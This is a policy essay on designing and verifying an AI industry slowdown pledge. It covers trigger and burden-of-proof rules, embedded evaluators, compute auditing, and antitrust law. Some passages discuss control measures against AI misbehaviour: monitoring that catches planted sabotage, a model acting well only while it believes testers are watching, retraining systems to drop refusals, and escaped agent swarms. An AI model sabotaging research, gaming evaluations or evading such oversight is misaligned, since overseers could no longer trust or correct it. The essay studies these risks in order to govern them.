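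OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI under its contract with Microsoft, so the contract needed a panel to guard against a premature declaration. A developer that has pledged to slow down gains by not declaring that it has reached the trigger, so a panel that can only verify the developer's declaration would never meet. Somebody else has to be able to start the process, such as a rival that has signed the same pledge, an evaluator with inside access, a regulator or a minimum number of the developer's own employees.

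### The dispute over sanctions on Iran

Giving others the right to start the process can lead to a fight about whether they used it properly. This happened with the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. The Council wanted to be able to restore them without letting Russia or China block the move, so it adopted an unusual procedure, known as snapback:

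1. Any state that is a participant in the deal can notify the Council of what it believes is a serious breach.
2. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.
3. If it does not pass that resolution, the old sanctions return automatically.

Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, so Russia could normally protect Iran from new sanctions. Under snapback, sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. The procedure did not require a court or panel to confirm the breach.

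The US tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued that the Council's 2015 resolution still listed the US as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed, and the Council took no action. The US announced in September that the sanctions were back, but almost no other country applied them, and the next administration withdrew the claim.

Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, tried again on 28 August 2025. Iran had far more enriched uranium than the deal allowed, so the main legal argument was whether the three European countries had the right to complain. Iran, Russia and China said the European countries had skipped steps in the deal's dispute process and had broken their own promises first. The European countries replied that they had begun that process in January 2020 and had spent years trying to resolve the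 matter.

On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, five short of the nine needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes a week later. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. The European Union restored its own sanctions, but Russia and China refused to recognise the UN sanctions. In October they and Iran declared that the 2015 resolution had expired and that nothing remained to enforce.

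The default worked as its drafters intended, because a deadlocked Council could not stop the sanctions from returning. But it did not make anyone accept the result. A pledge among AI companies could fail in the same way if one company reported that a rival had crossed the threshold and the rival replied that its accuser had secretly broken the pledge first.

Drafters can prevent some procedural objections by naming who may start the process and stating whether a company in breach loses that right. It should probably keep the right, because if the danger is real, one company's cheating is a poor reason to let another ignore the trigger. The pledge should also name someone to settle any remaining objections within a few days, without pausing the main deadline.

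### One dispute under two default rules

Suppose a developer has promised to halve the pace of its research once AI completes more than 50% of its research projects without human help, and an independent panel settles disputes. The panel receives two measurements of the same models. In the developer's own records, AI completed 58% of projects. An outside evaluator gave the models a new set of projects, and they completed 35%.

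The company argues that its records make the models look more capable than they are because staff give them the easiest work. A rival that signed the same pledge replies that the evaluator's test left out the company's best internal tools. Both objections are reasonable, and the panel thinks there is a 60% chance that AI has crossed the threshold. A better test would settle the matter but take 120 days.

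The pledge requires whoever has the burden of proof to convince the panel that they are at least 80% likely to be right. The outcome then depends on which rule the drafters chose:

- **Slow unless shown safe.** The company has to prove its case. It has shown only a 40% chance that it is below the threshold, so it must slow down. It could also concede that AI does most of the research and try to prove that continuing is safe anyway.
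- **Continue unless shown automated.** The rival has to prove its case. It has shown only a 60% chance that AI has crossed the threshold, so the company carries on.

The same panel has reached opposite results from the same evidence. Under these rules, the default determines the result whenever the panel puts the chance that the trigger has been met between 20% and 80%, unless the company can prove that continuing is safe anyway. The evidence about automated research could easily keep the panel's estimate in that range for a year or more.

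Deadlines matter as much as the default. Suppose the panel has to rule within 30 days and the company works at full speed until then. The drafters could also add an interim measure that bars the company from using its newest model in research from the first day of the dispute, which would reduce the pace to three-quarters of full speed. The measure ends when the slowdown starts or the better test is complete. The table shows how much research the company would do in the 120 days before the better test is ready, measured in days of full-speed work.

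| | Slow unless shown safe | Continue unless shown automated |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day deadline | 75 | 120 |
| 30-day deadline and interim measure | 68 | 90 |
| No deadline | 120 | 120 |
| No deadline, but interim measure | 90 | 90 |

Without a deadline, the panel would wait for the better test, and the strict rule would have no effect in the meantime. The interim measure halves the gap between the two rules, from 45 days of research to about 22. It is a good compromise when the panel is very unsure, because the company can resume using the model if it passes the better test.

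If the test clears it, the company will have needlessly lost 45 days of research under the strict rule with a 30-day deadline. If the test shows that AI had crossed the threshold, the lenient rule will have allowed 45 days of research that the pledge was meant to prevent. Drafters have to decide which mistake is worse. If wrongly continuing does harm H, wrongly slowing does harm L, and p is the chance that AI has crossed the threshold, slowing is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)L, which means p is greater than L/(L + H).

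The strict rule slows the company when p is above 20%, which makes sense if wrongly continuing is four times as bad as wrongly slowing. The lenient rule waits until p reaches 80%, which makes sense only if wrongly slowing is four times as bad as wrongly continuing. Someone who fears losing to China might defend that ratio for a long unilateral halt, but it is much harder to defend for a 90-day wait that every rival must also observe.

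Another reason to put the burden on the company is that it has the evidence. Under the lenient rule, the company gains from answering questions slowly and keeping poor records, because a challenger who can't see the data can't prove its case. The strict rule gives the company a strong reason to hand over the data quickly.

US health regulation shows how much the burden of proof can matter. A company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. For dietary supplements, the FDA usually has to show that a product is unsafe before banning it. The FDA proposed restrictions on the stimulant ephedra in 1997 but did not ban it from supplements until 2004, after reports linking it to heart attacks, strokes and deaths.

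A serious weakness of the strict rule is that a company may be unable to prove it is below a threshold even when it is. Anthropic had this problem with its tests for biological weapons. A company could then have to stay slow for years because measurement methods were poor. Drafters could limit this by shifting the burden of proof. The company would have to slow down for up to 90 days unless it proved it was below the threshold, and after that the challenger would have to prove it was not. The challenger would need full access to the company's data by then, or the company could wait out the 90 days.

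### Deciding when the slowdown can end

A company under a slowdown wants the adjudicator to rule quickly, so it no longer gains by avoiding tests. Instead, it gains by running many tests and submitting the best results. An adjudicator should therefore choose the tests itself, or require the company to register each test in advance and report all the results.

The default rule matters here too. Suppose the slowdown can end once the company's monitoring catches at least 95% of the acts of sabotage that testers plant in its research systems. The testers plant 59 acts, and whoever has the burden of proof must meet the usual standard of 95% confidence.

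| Acts missed out of 59 | What the test shows | Slow until shown safe | Resume unless shown unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The catch rate is above 95% | Resume | Resume |
| 1 to 6 | Neither side has proved its case | Stay slow | Resume |
| 7 or more | The catch rate is below 95% | Stay slow | Stay slow |

Both rules are often wrong with a test this small. If the monitoring catches 97% of sabotage, the company has about a 17% chance of catching all 59 acts, so the strict rule would usually delay a good system. If the monitoring catches only 90%, the company has about a 62% chance of missing six or fewer, so the lenient rule would usually approve a bad system. Planting several hundred acts would reduce both kinds of error. It would take longer, but the strict rule gives the company a reason to do it.

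A deadline can undo a strict rule, because the company only has to wait if the slowdown ends after six months whatever the tests show. A safer deadline would require the adjudicator to rule by a certain date and keep the slowdown in place if it missed that date. The company would then need a right of appeal, since an adjudicator afraid of being blamed for an accident might never approve anything.

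The adjudicator could also let the company speed up in stages, for example by allowing the newest model to work on a tenth of research projects for a month under close monitoring. If the monitoring missed planted sabotage, the adjudicator could withdraw permission before the model had done much of the work on its successor. A staged approach is less useful against a model that behaves well only while it thinks testers are watching, so the planted sabotage would have to be hard to tell from ordinary work.

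Different bodies can decide when a slowdown starts and when it ends. The decision to start a short slowdown has to be quick, and a mistake does relatively little harm, so an evaluator already working inside the company might be the best choice. The decision to end one can usually take longer, and a mistake could be irreversible, which is a good reason to give that decision to a regulator or a panel with no stake in the company. When Anthropic is clearly ahead, its policy does almost the reverse, requiring stronger proof to start a delay than to end it.

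## Whether rivals can check each other and lawfully agree

Under a reciprocal pledge, each company will keep to a slowdown only while it believes the others are doing the same, so rivals need a way to check one another. American companies also need to know that competition law lets them make the agreement. These needs conflict because an agreement that rivals can check and enforce looks more like a cartel.

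### What has to be visible

What rivals need to see depends on what the companies have promised:

- **New training runs.** If a company has promised not to train larger models, its rivals need to know that no large run is under way. A frontier run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy for months, which is hard to hide from anyone who can visit the data centre.
- **Computing power used for research.** Under a cap like the one Larsen and Dean propose, rivals need to know how the company divides its chips between research and everything else.
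- **Use of new models inside the company.** Under a waiting period, they need to know that nobody is using the newest model to work on its successor.

Internal use is the hardest of these to see. A model doing research can run on the same chips as a model answering customers, and the two may look much alike from outside. Internal use also needs few chips. If a developer's computers could run a million AI researchers, as Chan and colleagues expect after full automation, 1% of those computers could run 10,000. Those researchers would need many more chips to test their ideas, so their experiments might reveal the internal use. But a model can help without running experiments, for example by fixing the training code or picking the best of the human researchers' ideas.

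Testing finished models does not solve this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have often seen a model only shortly before its release, by which time the company may long have been using it internally. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, wants evaluators to work inside the companies and is preparing to supply some.

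### Evaluators inside the company

In September Amodei promised embedded evaluators who would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.

Anthropic acted on the promise fairly quickly, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

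Evaluators with this access could check Anthropic's 14-day waiting period by reading the records of who used the new model and what for. A company could get around the rule by training an older model on the new model's answers and giving the older model to its researchers. An evaluator who attends meetings and talks to staff is more likely to notice this than one who only reads logs.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

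The evaluators' authority matters most for a pledge, but a contract could address it. If the pledge treated expelling the evaluators as a breach, rivals would be free to speed up as soon as it happened. Staffing is harder to fix. Six people cannot follow everything that thousands of AI agents do, so they would have to rely on automated monitoring and check that the company had not tampered with it.

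How to fund evaluators is also unsettled. Anthropic is paying its evaluator, Accenture, but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Companies that had signed the same pledge could create such a pool, and no single company could then punish an evaluator by cutting its pay.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto its conclusions. This arrangement may be enough for checking a simple rule, because an evaluator can report that a company kept its new model out of research for 14 days without revealing anything about the model. It works less well for matters of judgement, such as METR's finding on the pace of research, which was heavily redacted.

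A reciprocal pledge also needs evaluators at every company that signs it. In the White House Accord, six companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and also covers internal controls and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Companies could keep that promise while giving auditors much less access than an employee has. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Until such standards exist, a clean report from one company may be much weaker evidence than one from another.

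### Counting computing power

Compute accounting works more like a financial audit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a data centre could show that it was not secretly training a large model:

1. Inspectors establish how many AI chips the data centre has.
2. The operator keeps a register of what the chips have done.
3. A verifier runs some of the declared jobs again, in a data centre that both sides trust, and compares the results with the register.
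4. The operator shows that the hours of chip time left unexplained are too few for a violation.

Suppose a company has a million chips and can account for 97% of their time over 90 days. That leaves about 65 million chip-hours unaccounted for. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is enough for a training run of about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The audit would therefore rule out a secret run of 10²⁷ operations, but not ninety runs at the 10²⁴ limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues later proposed, or a great deal of research by existing models.

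Rerunning jobs can catch false entries in the register. If 1% of the entries are false and a rerun always exposes them, rerunning 120 randomly chosen jobs gives a 70% chance of finding at least one false entry. That is just above the 69% needed at the trigger in the two-company example. The sample must be random, and the company must not know in advance which jobs the verifier will choose.

A repeat run shows what the chips computed but not for what purpose, so it cannot separate safety research from capabilities research. Checking a rule about purpose, such as a cap on capabilities research, would therefore require people who understand the work, in addition to auditors who can count chips. A rule that bars a particular model from all research is easier to check, but it also holds back safety work.

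### Tools for governments

Checking another country is harder than checking a company, because a state can use its intelligence services to cheat. Scher and Thiergart designed their report around that problem. They think countries could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to start very soon, but only with great political will and some cooperation from the countries under inspection. Most of the methods would take years to develop, but countries could often rely on physical access in the meantime.

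The table combines their estimates from November 2024 with Anthropic's later experience.

| Tool | What it can check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | How a company uses its models internally | In use at Anthropic, without common standards |
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a site has, and whether any leave | Ready, if a country lets inspectors in |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any claim | Ready, with strong precedents |
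| Re-running declared jobs | Whether a register of chip use is accurate | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Limits on data flowing between groups of chips | Whether the groups could train a model together | Needs small changes to existing technology, and physical access |
| Chips that report their location | Whether chips have moved | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Whether chips are doing the declared work | One version might take less than two years to design and test |

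Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow the chips from the factory. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so a search for one enormous building could miss a training run spread over many small ones.

Limits on data flow look especially promising for preventing large training runs. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. Those chips could still run a model that answers questions in text, but they could not efficiently join thousands of others to train one. This leaves a serious gap in a pledge about automated research, because chips that can run such a model can also run automated researchers.

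To control that kind of use, inspectors need to know about every running copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. This would suit a waiting period well, since the new model would stay in one place until the wait ended, but the approach would be useless if someone had already stolen a copy.

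Whistleblowers need no new technology, but automation may make them less useful. Suppose each person who knows about a breach has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 87% if 200 people know, but only 18% if AI does most of the work and 20 people know. Companies could partly make up for this by training AI systems to refuse to violate agreements. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the company had not retrained the systems to stop refusing.

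### Promises that inspectors cannot check

Inspectors can find out what a country is doing now, but not what it will do once it is far ahead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study this problem for a different commitment, a US promise not to use powerful AI to threaten its adversaries' survival. They find that it has the same two weaknesses as a company's pledge. AI could make the country so strong that today's penalties seem trivial, and its leaders could come to want different things.

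Public promises do little about either problem. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the US seemed to benefit. They see more potential in measures that make the promise difficult or impossible to break, though many of these depend on technology that does not exist yet. For a slowdown, the nearest equivalent would be chips that cannot be used in a large training run.

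They are more hopeful if China doubts that the US could ever gain a decisive advantage, or that it would want to use one against China. A modest reassurance might then be enough, and it would only have to last until the situation changed. They also note that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American power, so Beijing might blame Washington for a secret training run that the White House knew nothing about.

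### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are one such kind, because when competitors supply less, customers usually pay more or get less.

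*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why a joint pause could fall into that category. Formally, it is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If a court saw the pause as a limit on output, the companies could not defend it by showing that it made people safer.

Safety might not be an adequate defence under the rule of reason either. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on members bidding against one another on price by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who are not their customers.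 But a company that relied on this argument would risk years of litigation.

### How much risk each design carries

Felstead bases his ranking on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which he considers the most developed proposal for a coordinated pause. It has five steps:

1. Testers examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
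3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

The third step turns one company's precaution into a coordinated pause and creates most of the legal risk. If AI took over most of the research at one of four companies, all four would stop work on similar models, including a company whose own model had passed the test. That company's customers would get a worse product because of what happened at a competitor.

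The scheme can work with different degrees of commitment. The table gives Felstead's view of the legal risk in each case, and adds the main reason a rival might not rely on the promise.

| Design | Legal risk | Why a rival might not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Any company can resume whenever it likes |
| Each company signs its own contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work | The auditor may lack access, or a company may end its contract |
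| The companies sign a joint agreement | High, because a court could condemn it outright | Companies may cheat, though the agreement can include checks and penalties |
| A statute requires every company to stop | Low, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy | It may not cover foreign companies, and legislators can repeal it |

The terms that would make companies keep to a joint pause would also be the best evidence against it in court. Plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and a document requiring each company to notify the others, admit inspectors and pay for any breach would largely prove it. A vague understanding would be harder to prove, but no company could safely rely on it.

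The shared auditor seems the best of the private designs. If METR or another evaluator worked inside several companies, it could tell each of them whether the others were following the rules, without revealing their research plans or customer lists. This would protect trade secrets and avoid some of the information sharing that worries competition authorities. A court could still decide that separate contracts with the same auditor, all requiring the same pause, amounted to a single agreement.

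Even a public offer to slow down if others do carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, for stating on a public call with investors the terms on which it would end a price war with its only competitor. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the competitor had not agreed to anything. Regulators might be more lenient about an offer concerning safety than one concerning prices, but a careful lawyer would probably advise a chief executive to make the offer to Congress rather than to a rival.

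### The lawsuit over Amodei's proposal

Six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent other subscribers in a class action, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They say the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this made subscriptions less valuable.

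The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), it cites Amodei writing that coordinating the pace of AI development would need an antitrust waiver and Altman saying that OpenAI would not wait for one.

These statements are awkward for the companies, but they are weak evidence of an agreement, because several chief executives can support the same idea without agreeing to do anything. A signed reciprocal pledge would give the next plaintiffs much stronger evidence.

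US antitrust law lets successful plaintiffs recover three times their losses. If a six-month slowdown reduced the value of 10 million $20-a-month subscriptions by 10%, subscribers would lose $120 million and could recover $360 million. The largest developers could afford that, but business customers might claim far more. State attorneys general could also bring their own cases, even if the federal government approved of the slowdown.

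The users do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). US law generally protects such requests, even when companies make them together and the rule they want would reduce competition. The four companies can therefore lobby together for a legal limit on the pace of AI development with much less risk than agreeing on a limit themselves.

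### Exemptions, guidance and statutes

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), critics outside the administration, call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

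Competition lawyers mostly seem to want something less than an antitrust exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts about agreements to slow AI. Most opposed an exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the agencies should weigh safety against competition at all, because they have no expertise in safety and *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) may forbid it.

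The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into replacing them, and Felstead notes that several respondents asked for protection for joint safety work. The Chamber's experts were still calling for guidance in mid-November, and the agencies do not seem to have issued new guidelines by early December.

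Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. This is probably right for sharing test methods or reporting incidents, but a pause is a harder case. Neither a letter nor new guidelines would stop customers or states from suing. Guidance would help most if it led courts to weigh a pause under the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright.

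A statute would remove most of the legal risk. If Congress required developers to stop at a set threshold, or to observe the waiting period that Amodei proposes, companies that complied would be following the law rather than conspiring. But the statute would protect only what it required. If it set a 60-day wait and the companies agreed among themselves on 120, the extra 60 days would carry much the same risk as before. Felstead considered legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

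### Talks between the US and China

An American statute could not make a Chinese developer slow down, except perhaps by restricting its access to American chips and customers. Otherwise, the two governments would need to reach an agreement, and by late 2026 they had taken only a small step towards one.

Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to the US in September, and Amodei welcomed the steps the White House took towards an incident hotline. Despite the progress at the summit, by 2 October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports.

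If a swarm of AI agents escaped from one country and attacked computers in the other, the first country's government could use a hotline to explain that the attack was an accident and share what it knew about stopping it. But a hotline does not let either side check how the other uses its chips, and it does not require either government to slow AI development.

The Cold War suggests that going from a hotline to inspections can take a long time. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not sign a nuclear arms treaty with extensive on-site inspections until 1987. Their early treaties on missile numbers relied largely on satellites to count silos. Satellite photos of a data centre cannot show which model is running inside or whether that model is designing its successor.
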